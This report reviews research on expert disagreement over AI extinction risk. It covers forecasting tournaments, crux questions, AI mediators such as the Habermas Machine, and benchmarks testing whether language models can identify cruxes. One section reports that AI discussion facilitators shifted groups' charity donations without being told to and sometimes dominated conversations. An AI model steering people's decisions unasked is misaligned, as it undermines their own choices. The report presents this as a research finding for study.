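| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | 16.5 points |
| Risk estimate now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Estimate after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Estimate after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

If the chance of a yes is about 22%, the expected gap is 21.7 points, only one point less than now. On the researchers' logarithmic measure, the reduction is 5.35%. (They give the expected gap as 21.48 points, apparently by applying that percentage to the original 22.7.)

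All the convergence between Blake and Yael comes from Yael becoming less worried if METR finds nothing, because Blake's estimate barely changes. Sceptics with very low estimates can't consistently expect to raise them much. Someone at 0.1% can assign at most a 10% chance to later raising their estimate to 1% or higher, since any greater chance would already put their present estimate above 0.1%. Most of the convergence therefore has to come from concerned participants lowering their estimates. But if METR finds nothing, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall only from 25% to about 23%, probably because AI would still have 70 years in which to become dangerous.

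Blake and Yael also don't disagree enough about the crux itself. The question is a much better crux for another pair, Flint and Riley. Flint, a sceptic, gives METR a 1% chance of finding these abilities, while Riley, who is concerned, gives it 55%. On the researchers' measure, the answer would remove 23% of their disagreement, more than four times as much as for Blake and Yael.

The groups did disagree sharply about some other events, but often those events had little bearing on their estimates of the risk. The median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that the US government would require tests of AI systems before release, and the median sceptic gave 10%. Neither would have changed their estimate of the risk after learning the answer. A good crux is an event that the two sides predict differently but agree is important, and few of the study's questions met both conditions.

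The Forecasting Research Institute argues that people who disagree a lot are unlikely to have a single question that would greatly reduce their disagreement, because if one existed, they would already disagree less. This doesn't strictly follow, since one question in the example above closes nearly half of a 22-point gap. But the two experts in that example were 50 points apart on the crux, and a disagreement that large about the next few years would probably have come up early in eight weeks of conversation. The researchers also never asked how participants would respond to several answers at once. A few cruxes together might close much more of the gap than one, unless they mostly provide the same information. The institute invited readers to find better questions, and CruxBench now tests whether language models can name the crux of a dispute.

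The answers to some questions would push the two sides further apart. The worst such question was whether the alignment researchers would halve their estimates. Riley, at 30%, would drop to 15% if they did and rise to about 34% if they didn't. The sceptic Claire, at one in a billion, would not change her estimate either way. Both think the researchers probably won't change their minds, so the most likely result is that Riley becomes more worried and the gap widens.

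People can also agree that a question matters but disagree about which answer is bad. Participants considered whether world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, which would suggest very powerful AI. This question had the highest value of information for the concerned group. But across both groups, ten people said such growth would make them more worried, eight said it would make them less worried, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought it would show that people can control powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was close. A mediator who asked only whether growth was a crux would miss this disagreement.

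### The next thousand years

The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the institute asked about a wider range of harms over a longer period. The harms included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average human well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. Over a thousand years, the median forecast was 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics, but the two groups expected the harm at different times.

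| Period | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |

(Medians for separate periods don't have to add up to the median for the whole.)

Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with the sceptics giving this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics expected some important tasks to still need people, and AI's physical abilities to lag behind its cognitive ones. They also gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist but not be widely deployed, compared with 4% from the concerned group.

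Some of this agreement comes from the wider definition of harm, since the groups remained far apart on extinction. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, while the sceptics gave 0.02%. Someone who expects the danger after 2200 also has much less reason to support drastic action now than someone who expects it before 2050. But the thousand-year figures still give a mediator a useful starting point. Many sceptics do not think AI is safe, and several called their own estimates worryingly high. The two sides could discuss what would make the danger arrive sooner or later.

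### Different starting points

The researchers' last explanation is that the groups reason differently about the world in general. Both agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while concerned participants thought it was the claim that people would survive alongside something more intelligent than themselves, since the arrival of humans led to the extinction of many large mammals.

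A concerned participant with the alias Teshi described two ways of estimating the risk. Sceptics tend to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned people tend to do the same with the things that must go right for humanity to survive. With five steps at 50% each, the first method gives a 3% risk of extinction and the second gives 97%. Neither list is obviously right, and eight weeks of arguing about individual steps would not necessarily lead anyone to switch lists.

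This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it directly. The evidence comes from what participants wrote and which experts they trusted. The researchers did not measure worldviews separately from opinions about AI, and they admit they don't know why people prefer one way of reasoning to the other. Professional training, personality and social incentives might all contribute.

### How the forecasts stand in late 2026

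Most of the questions will not resolve until 2030, but the 2023 answers already show that some of them should matter little to the dispute. One was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem.

The median concerned participant gave this breakthrough a 10% chance, and the median sceptic gave it 20%. Neither group expected learning whether it would happen to change its view of the risk much. The median concerned participant said they would put the risk at 20% if the breakthrough happened and about 24% if it did not. The median sceptic's figures were 0.12% and 0.10%. By the participants' own estimates, the question was therefore a poor crux, even though such a breakthrough might seem alarming.

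In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters, the more sceptical group, expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while experts expected it in 2030. It happened in 2025. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters gave a 9.7% probability to AI benchmark results that later occurred, and that both groups badly underestimated AI progress. These results count against the sceptics' expectation of slow progress, but neither side has been clearly more accurate across all the tournament questions scored so far.

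The METR question matters more. A yes could come at any time before the end of 2030 and would widen the gap between Blake and Yael. A no would narrow it but can't be final until the deadline, although each year without a yes should make Yael a little less worried. The two sides could also end up arguing about whether the question had resolved if they read its criteria differently. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that, on one reading, evading deactivation is much harder than the other two abilities, because a model built for specialized hardware would need the skills of a team of engineers.

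### Newcomers move more than experts

The 22 participants knew the arguments well by the end. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows that people hearing them for the first time behave differently. In March 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on why advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and then the audience asked questions. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed matching anonymous surveys before and after. They chose among seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded.

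The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. How much people moved depended heavily on what they already knew.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Did not move | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
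| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The experts' downward move comes from two people and could easily be chance (p = 0.25). The decline in movement as familiarity rises is much better supported. It doesn't seem to be explained by the better informed starting out more worried, since familiarity did not correlate significantly with people's first answers.

The increase among newcomers does not show that they became more accurate. Soares had far more time to make his case than anyone had to oppose it, and he and Kestin wrote the study. Some people may also have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard, even in an anonymous survey. Newcomers also became more confident, by an average of 0.8 points on a five-point scale, after about an hour of hearing mainly one side.

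The simplest explanation for the pattern is that experts had already heard most of the arguments. That fits the 2023 study, in which the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the dispute but the group's median rose by 0.02 percentage points. Experiments that test AI mediators on the general public could therefore greatly overstate how far those mediators would move experts.

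## AI mediators that write statements of common ground

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the best-known AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It reads what each member of a group thinks, then writes a statement of common ground that as many of them as possible will endorse. Its aim is agreement on a text rather than closer estimates. Members of the British public preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and their groups became slightly less divided. Newer experiments with AI facilitators in live discussions found no significant gain in agreement. In the dispute over AI risk, a system like this could help the two camps write policies, but it could also produce statements that people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 25% both sign without resolving their disagreement.

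### How the Habermas Machine works

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the system on groups of about five people who never talked to each other. Each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, took about 15 minutes:

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, usually with reasons. The average length was 65 words.
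2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the 16 candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats the drafting and voting to produce several winning statements.
5. The participants rank those statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks the one that goes back to the group.
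6. Each person privately writes a critique of it.
7. The system produces revised statements in the same way, now using the critiques as well. The participants rank these and then choose between the best first statement and the best revised one.

The mediation therefore consists entirely of caucuses. Both models learned from earlier groups, the first from statements that participants had rated highly and the second from participants' rankings of statements. The second model scores every statement for each person. If two statements score a and b, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)), so a lead of one point means a 73% chance. The team also tested versions of the system with parts removed. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulated election contributed most to endorsement.

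The voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares statements two at a time, and a statement that beats every other one wins. If the results go in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the method compares the strength of the chains of victories. Near-copies of a statement don't split its vote, which matters when a language model writes all the candidates.

Suppose five AI experts use the system to describe the risk of an existential catastrophe. Two put it at 25%, two at 1% and one at 5%, and they would rank three candidates like this:

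| Candidate statement | Two experts at 25% | Two experts at 1% | One expert at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The risk is about one in four | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| B. The risk is about one in a hundred | 3rd | 1st | 3rd |
| C. The risk is serious but uncertain | 2nd | 2nd | 1st |

Statement C wins because it beats both A and B by three votes to two, although only one expert ranks it first. If a third expert at 25% replaces the one at 5%, A beats both B and C by three votes to two. The result depends on who is in the group, as it does in a Delphi study. The vote alone does not protect a minority, so any protection has to come from the drafting and the critiques.

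### Experiments with the British public

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and chose one member of each at random to mediate. These mediators received some training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the system's statement 56% of the time and the human mediator's 44%.

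That is a modest advantage over amateur mediators. This experiment also left out the critiques, and a professional mediator would have asked questions before writing. The machine's statements were longer (126 words against 105), but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, but no better at summarizing the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

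Critiques improved the statements. Participants chose the revised statement over the first one about two thirds of the time. In a separate experiment, everyone wrote critiques, but the system ignored the critiques when writing some of the new statements. Groups ranked those statements lower, so participants did not prefer the revised statements just because they had put more work into them.

To measure division, the researchers asked people before and after whether they agreed with a position such as "Taxes are too high". They subtracted the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's. A group split three to two scores 20, a group split four to one scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100. The average score rose by about eight points. One person joining the larger side in a group of five adds 40 points, so the rise equals one such switch in every five groups. In one set of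 groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%.

This measure records only which side people are on, so it counts a move from "somewhat disagree" to "somewhat agree" but not one from "strongly disagree" to "somewhat disagree". It would not count a change in an expert's estimate of AI risk from 25% to 15%.

Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without any mediation, and their groups did not become less divided. But division also seemed to fall in rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the benefit may come from having a third party, human or AI, write a shared statement.

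After 60% of rounds, participants said their view had not changed, and after 30% they said it had moved closer to the group's. Yet after two thirds of rounds, they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of what they now thought. Many apparently saw the group's text as compatible with a view they had not changed.

The system's statements represented minority opinions fairly well. Tessler and colleagues placed each opinion and statement on a numerical scale from agreement to disagreement and estimated how much weight the statements gave to each side. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and their opinions received 29% of the weight in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. But the majority grew in roughly 30% of rounds and the minority in 20–26%, so on balance minorities lost supporters.

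Finally, the researchers ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people recruited to match the UK population. It met for an hour a week over three weeks. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements had caused the shifts. But the assembly heard no expert testimony and the system did not check facts, so the results don't show whether people's beliefs became more accurate.

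### Live facilitation in 2026

A facilitator in a live discussion has a harder job, because people interrupt, change the subject and agree before they have given reasons. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on such discussions, with 879 participants (846 different people, since a few took part twice). Groups of three divided real money, $7,200 in total, among charities. In each of three rounds, members privately split a budget between three charities, discussed it by text for five minutes, then privately split it again. They knew that groups whose final splits were closer would have more say over the payout.

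The larger experiment, with 675 participants, compared two AI facilitators with no facilitator. One summarized the discussion. The other stepped in when it detected particular problems, such as a silent member or agreement without reasons. On the consensus scale, 100 means that all three members gave identical answers.

| Average per round | No facilitator | Summarizing facilitator | Problem-spotting facilitator |
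|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus before discussion | 88.7 | 87.6 | 87.9 |
| Consensus after discussion | 95.9 | 96.1 | 95.0 |
| Increase in consensus | 7.1 | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Felt heard and understood (out of 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Messages from the three members | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality in members' messages (variance) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |

Neither facilitator raised consensus significantly, yet participants preferred having one. Many said the facilitator had made the discussion more inclusive, but participants did not contribute more equally or feel more heard. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". In the smaller experiment, which compared three AI models with minimal instructions, the facilitators sometimes dominated the conversation. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote an average of 539 words per discussion, while the three people together wrote 116.

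The facilitators also changed where the money went, although nobody had told them to favor any charity. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the problem-spotting facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with the summarizing one. The larger shift is about a sixth of the 33% each charity would get in an equal split. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so another study should confirm the result.

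Transcripts suggest that the facilitators shifted the money by repeating some proposals. In one group, a member suggested giving 40% to each of two animal charities and 20% to a charity for orphans. Another member had split everything evenly between the animal charities but was willing to change. The facilitator restated both proposals, and the first member then offered to accept the even split. Soon afterward the facilitator formally proposed that split to the group, though it also asked whether anyone wanted to argue for a small amount for the orphans. The group ended with the even split.

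The same thing could happen with probabilities. A facilitator who keeps repeating one expert's 25% estimate gives it an importance that nobody chose. Showing everyone's estimates together, as a Delphi study does, would be safer.

### Why the two results differ

The two studies used different baselines. The Habermas Machine reduced division more than reading other people's opinions did, but the researchers did not compare it with open discussion. The charity study compared its facilitators with unfacilitated conversation, which itself raised consensus by seven points. A group that talked freely about the voting age might therefore have converged as much as one that used the Habermas Machine.

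The studies also measured different things. A statement can include both sides' concerns, but a budget has to add up to 100%. Someone who wants to give 60% to aid for Sudan and someone who wants to give 20% could both endorse a sentence about the importance of urgent need and still be 40 points apart in their allocations. Estimates of AI risk are more like the budget in this respect.

The charity task also left little room for improvement, because the median group without a facilitator already scored 100 after its discussion. The study therefore can't show that facilitation would fail in a bitter dispute. People who said they cared more about the outcome were less likely to prefer having no facilitator (a correlation of −0.32), and experts on AI risk care a great deal.

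Timing may matter too. The Habermas Machine had everyone's full opinion before it wrote anything, whereas a live facilitator has to decide when to speak. *CC-MEDIATION* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on simulated arguments between people from different cultures, asking at which point a mediator should step in. The models picked the right turn between 11% and 36% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. These were older models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. After training on similar dialogues, three of the smaller ones got more than 91% right. Models therefore seem able to learn timing, at least in scripted arguments where the conflict starts at a known point.

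### Tools that aim at understanding

Some AI tools try to improve the conversation without trying to change people's views. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, paired 1,574 Americans who disagreed about gun regulation and had them chat online. In some pairs, the language model GPT-3 suggested ways for one person to rephrase a message before sending it. The suggestions restated the partner's point, acknowledged the partner's view or made the message more polite. People accepted two thirds of the suggestions.

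The partners of those who received suggestions rated the conversation about four percentage points higher. They also became more willing to respect opponents' right to argue their case, by about 2.5 points, or about six in the longest conversations. Views on gun policy changed no more than in ordinary chats. The researchers found no lasting effect nearly three months later.

This looks like better mutual understanding without convergence, but the study measured whether people felt understood, not whether they could state the other side's case. Someone who sends an AI-written sentence that shows understanding may not have understood the other side at all. A mediator between AI experts should therefore have each expert restate the other's view without help.

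Sway, a chat platform for students, also aims to promote understanding. It pairs students who disagree and adds an AI guide that asks questions and points out hidden assumptions. Heterodox Academy (2026), a group that promotes open debate in universities and supports Sway, says more than 11,000 students have used it. In *The Disagreement Lab* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026), Sway's co-founder Simon Cullen reports that close to half of participants in almost 14,000 conversations were surprised by the quality of the other side's arguments. In *How HxA Members Are Teaching Constructive Disagreement with Sway*, Heterodox Academy also claims significant gains in openness and understanding. The outcome data are limited and lack a comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of this comes from the AI and how much from talking to someone who disagrees.

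*Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CONSIDER, a University of Oxford prototype whose design would suit experts preparing to meet an opponent, though it has no outcome data yet. One AI agent asks for the user's view and the reasons behind it, then writes a summary that the user corrects. A second agent writes a profile of someone who rejects that view, including their values and main claims. A third argues from the profile and tries to establish whether the disagreement is about facts or values. Fixing the profile in advance should stop this agent from gradually giving in to the user. The user then receives an analysis of where the two positions agree and differ.

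Hohnen-Ford and colleagues also explain why they don't measure success by how far people's opinions move. Someone who goes from 7 to 4 on an opinion scale after talking to a chatbot may have reconsidered, but may also be tired or deferring to the chatbot because it sounds confident. Their own tool has risks too, since users may treat the conversation as a contest or come away more entrenched.

A tool can also ask people to examine their own reasoning before they meet. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) includes instructions for a chatbot that asks users to explain step by step how something would work, so that they notice what they know and what they only assume. Like the step-by-step explanations of policies, this exercise may not moderate anyone's opinions. The Constructive Dialogue Institute's *Can AI Teach Dialogue Skills*, a review of such tools for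 universities, concludes that the risks are lower when the AI's role is narrower.

### Objections to aiming for agreement

The philosopher of technology Henrik Skaug Sætra argues in *Computation and Deliberation* (BLOG@CACM) that people who only exchange text with a machine are not deliberating. In his view, people learn what others value through friction with each other. He points out that the Habermas Machine experiments did not measure whether participants came to respect or trust each other. The system may have found "a linguistic compromise" that left the real tensions unresolved.

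In their 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues concede that caucuses leave little room for trust and empathy. They say it is an open question whether a good proposal needs either, and note that in surveys participants often reported learning about other views and almost never felt unwanted pressure. These results only partly address the concern, because learning about an opponent's view is different from being able to work with the opponent. Caucusing seemed to harm that ability in Maryland's custody mediations.

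Other critics object to consensus as a target. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes an argument by Volpe that the system is based on a misreading of Habermas, who did not think deliberation should be organized around consensus. It also cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that the choice of target, training data and voting method builds in a particular idea of what deliberation is for.

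Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground doesn't have to mean a single shared opinion. A statement can include both agreement and disagreement, and people may endorse it because they think the process was fair. This defends the method well but makes the results harder to interpret. If people endorse a statement because it describes everyone fairly, a high endorsement score is no evidence that they agree with each other.

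Sætra also worries that people will examine a statement less critically if they believe the machine that wrote it is neutral. The charity experiments give this concern some support, since participants liked facilitators that were shifting their money.

### Vague agreement about AI risk

Searching for statements that everyone will endorse favors those that leave out whatever people disagree about. An expert who puts the risk at 1% and one who puts it at 25% could both sign "AI poses a serious risk that deserves more research". They could even both sign a statement with a number, such as "The risk is at least 1%", and remain 24 percentage points apart. Neither would sign "The risk is between 5% and 10%". The most informative statements about the size of the risk are the ones that at least one expert will reject.

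Tessler and colleagues recognize a version of this problem, warning that simply scaling up the method could produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance", although the statements in their small groups were informative. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 groups of ten, finding common ground in each, and then merging the results in stages. That would make the process easier to check, but each merger could drop more details that someone dislikes. Even small groups of AI experts could produce bland statements, because their views are so far apart.

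A common-ground statement is therefore close to useless for estimates. It can also do harm if journalists or politicians take it as a sign that the experts have converged. To report what experts think about the probability of a catastrophe, a mediator should publish each expert's estimate and the reasons for it.

Policies are different, because people can support the same measure for different reasons. Suppose the two experts agree that mandatory safety tests would cut the risk by a tenth and that a halt to AI development would cut it by half. They also agree on what each policy costs. Both would accept the cost of tests if they reduced the risk by at least 0.05 percentage points, and the cost of a halt if it reduced the risk by at least 2 points.

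| Policy | Reduction needed to justify the cost | Reduction expected by the expert at 25% | Reduction expected by the expert at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety tests | 0.05 points | 2.5 points | 0.1 points |
| Halt to development | 2 points | 12.5 points | 0.5 points |

Both experts should support the tests, and only the worried one should support the halt. They can agree on a precise text about testing even though their estimates still differ 25-fold. An AI mediator could search many versions of a policy for ones that impose a small enough burden for the sceptic and are effective enough for the worried expert. Independent audits may be one such policy, since *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* both endorsed them.

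The Habermas Machine would need several changes before it could mediate between AI experts. Its second model was trained to predict the preferences of the British public, and there are too few AI experts to train a new one in the same way, though current general-purpose models may predict their rankings well enough. The system would also need to check facts. It also assumes that people state their views sincerely. People can't gain from exaggerating how strongly they feel in a ranked vote, because only the order counts, but an expert could still describe a more extreme position than they hold to pull the text toward it. Experts who hope to influence legislation have more reason to try this than volunteers in a study.

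The mediator also doesn't have to produce a single statement. *Habermolt* (2026) describes two alternatives. Polis, an online platform, has people vote on short statements and groups those who vote alike, which shows where the groups differ. Another method selects a set of statements that represents views in proportion to how many people hold them. Either would preserve disagreements that a single text might hide. For AI risk, a mediator could write one text on the policies both camps want and another on the cruxes that divide them.

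Policy texts can be vague too. Both camps might endorse "reasonable safeguards for powerful AI" when one means a licensing system and the other a voluntary code. A mediator can check for this by privately asking each signatory how the text applies to specific cases, such as whether a small company could release a model that had failed one safety test. If their answers differ, the signatories have agreed only on the wording.

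## Tests of whether language models can name the crux

Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study came up with about 250 possible cruxes, but even the best would have done little to narrow the disagreement. A language model could quickly suggest thousands, but a mediator needs the few that matter. In tests so far, the best models have been only slightly better than a random baseline at naming questions whose answers change a forecast. Models seem more useful when asked to compare finished arguments than when asked simply for the crux.

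### Questions that move a market

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) gave eight language models 293 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. If a bet that pays $1 when an event happens costs 24 cents, the traders together put the event's probability at about 24%. For each Polymarket question, a model had to propose its own yes-or-no question that would be answered within a window of at most 30 days. A proposal was good if its answer moved the price of the Polymarket bet.

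Suppose the main question is whether the US will enter a recession in the next two years. A good crux, according to Dai and colleagues, is whether investment in AI data centers will stop growing in the next six months. Whether the Democrats will win the House of Representatives is less directly connected to a recession, and whether the economy will "show signs of weakness" is too vague to answer.

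All eight models saw the same news articles from before the window, and none could search the web. Another model then searched the news to find out whether and when each proposed question had been answered. People who checked a sample agreed with it 93% of the time. The researchers compared the average price in the 24 hours before the answer with the average in the 24 hours after. If the price moves from p to p′, the proposal's score in bits is

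p′ × log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) × log₂((1 − p′)/(1 − p)).

Suppose traders give a candidate a 90% chance of winning an election, and a scandal cuts this to 50%. A model that had asked whether there would be a scandal scores 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.1), or about 0.74 bits. The traders are now less certain who will win, so a score based on the fall in uncertainty would be negative (−0.53 bits), even though they have learned something.

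The average of these scores is an estimate of value of information, the expected reduction in uncertainty from learning an answer. Calculating it for a single crux requires the price after a yes and the price after a no, but the researchers see only one. Averaging over many questions solves this. Suppose the scandal had a 20% chance of happening, and the candidate was certain to win without it. If it didn't happen, the price would rise from 90% to 100%, for a score of 0.15 bits, compared with 0.74 bits if it did. The expected score is then 0.2 × 0.74 + 0.8 × 0.15, or about 0.27 bits, which equals the crux's value of information. A single score is weak evidence of how good a question was, but an average over 293 questions is better evidence of how good the model is at proposing them.

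| Source of the question | Average score (bits) | Average price change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.014 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.012 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.012 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.010 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.010 | 1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 | 1.9 |
| Random moment in the window | 0.007 | 1.9 |
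| Best moment, chosen in hindsight | 0.129 | 13.1 |

Prices move all the time, so the fair comparison is with a random moment in the same window. Only the top three models scored significantly higher than this baseline, and Dai and colleagues did not correct for having tested eight. Even for the best model, the price moved only 0.8 percentage points more than at a random moment. One reason is that 64% of the proposed questions got a "no" only because the window closed before the event happened, which often moves the price very little. The hindsight figure is not a realistic target, since some of the largest moves came from events nobody could have foreseen.

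More capable models asked better questions. Their scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the Epoch Capability Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. But this correlation comes from eight models whose scores have wide margins of error. When the researchers scored models by the fall in uncertainty instead, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, came fourth and GPT-5.4 came sixth. They couldn't fairly test the newest models, which might have learned the outcomes during training. Those models would probably do better if the correlation holds, but nobody knows by how much.

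The questions also helped other forecasters. Three smaller models forecast the main events, with and without knowing the answer to one proposed question. Answers to Claude Opus 4.6's questions cut the forecasts' average squared error from 0.198 to 0.176, where a perfect forecaster scores 0 and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. GPT-5.4's questions helped less, apparently because many were about public announcements instead of concrete actions. The forecasters received each answer before anyone could have known it, so the experiment shows how useful the answers were, not how well the models would forecast in practice.

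Small differences in a question's wording had large effects on its score. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre in October 2025, traders bet on whether any would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6's question was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1's was whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. When the police announced two arrests, the price rose from about 24% to 43%, and Claude's question scored 0.135 bits. DeepSeek's scored only 0.002 because the charges came four days later, after traders had already reacted to the arrests. Similarly, if a question about whether AI systems can evade shutdown has criteria that are too strict, experts may change their minds long before it resolves.

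### What market prices can't measure

CruxBench instructed the models to look for questions that would bring two disagreeing forecasters closer together, but its score doesn't measure whether the questions do so. Suppose a price is the average of two traders' estimates, 30% and 70%. News that raises both estimates by 10 points moves the price from 50% to 60%. That scores 0.029 bits, nearly twice the best model's average, yet the traders are still 40 points apart. If the news instead moves both traders to 50%, they agree, but the score is zero because the price hasn't changed.

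Measuring value of discrimination, the expected change in the gap between two people's estimates, requires estimates from each person, but CruxBench has only the market's. A model could therefore rank first on CruxBench and still be poor at finding questions that divide sceptics from people worried about AI.

No market offers a price for an AI catastrophe by 2100 that could be used in the same way. Such a price would also be hard to trust, since nobody could collect on a bet that humanity would die out. A model that can identify which arrest or court ruling will matter next month may not be able to identify what evidence from the next five years should change a forecast for 2100.

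### Comparing many answers

A mediator needs to find out what a particular group of people disagree about. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this task using forecasts by language models in place of people. Each forecast is a rollout, which is one complete answer, with its reasoning, sampled from a model. The same model can produce quite different rollouts for the same question. In the study, a question counts as a crux if the rollouts disagree on it and its answer could have changed their conclusions.

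They compared three ways of finding cruxes:

- A model predicts the cruxes in advance, without seeing any rollouts.
- A model reads one rollout and lists the facts on which its forecast depends.
- A model reads two rollouts at a time and lists the factual questions on which they take different sides, until it has compared every pair.

The rollouts covered 59 games in the US college basketball tournament and 15 events from Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. Each game had nine rollouts, or 36 pairs. Different pairs often produced the same crux in different words, and after the researchers merged these paraphrases, the median game had 28 distinct cruxes. They also compared rollouts that picked the same winner, because two forecasters can back the same team for conflicting reasons.

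For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one predicted crux was whether free throws would be decisive. One crux found by comparing the rollouts was how often Iowa State had forced turnovers in an earlier game. For the question of whether Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy, a predicted crux was whether it would keep enough cash. Comparing the rollouts also turned up a rival airline's bankruptcy and a specific measure of Frontier's financial distress.

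To measure how well two methods agreed, Reber and colleagues took up to 25 cruxes from each and grouped those that the same evidence would settle. The overlap is the share of groups that contain cruxes from both methods. This share is hard to interpret on its own, because a crux unlike any other forms its own group and can never count as shared. They therefore kept the groups fixed and repeatedly shuffled the labels for which method each crux came from, recalculating the overlap each time.

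Suppose a model predicts three cruxes, the comparison of rollouts finds three, and these six form groups of three, two and one. The overlap is the share of groups that contain both predicted and found cruxes. If the labels "predicted" and "found" are assigned at random, the group of three contains both kinds 90% of the time, the pair does 60% of the time, and the single crux never does, so the average overlap is 50%. If only the group of three actually contains both kinds, the overlap is 33%, which is lower than the average we would expect if both methods drew at random from the same pool of questions.

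The table compares the first two methods with the cruxes found by comparing many rollouts.

| How the model found the cruxes | Basketball: overlap | Basketball: shuffled | Metaculus: overlap | Metaculus: shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted in advance | 13.4% | 39.2% | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| Read off one rollout | 18.8% | 25.1% | 48.5% | 44.0% |

(The shuffled figures differ between rows because the sets of cruxes differ. For the second row, the researchers also left out any crux they had found by comparing that same rollout with another.)

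The predicted cruxes scored below the shuffled figure in 55 of the 59 games and 13 of the 15 events. The questions the models predicted were therefore quite different from the ones on which the rollouts disagreed. This doesn't mean that the models would have done better by guessing, since a list of irrelevant questions would have scored lower still. Reading one rollout worked much better. For the Metaculus events, the cruxes from one rollout looked like a random sample of those from many. In basketball, they matched only 29% of the cruxes from many rollouts, compared with 38% for the shuffled labels.

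Vagueness explains only part of the problem. In basketball, 91% of the cruxes from many rollouts included a specific value, such as a team's turnover rate, compared with 32% of the predicted cruxes. When the researchers prompted the model for more specific predictions, it produced them, but their overlap with the cruxes from rollouts stayed at about 17%.

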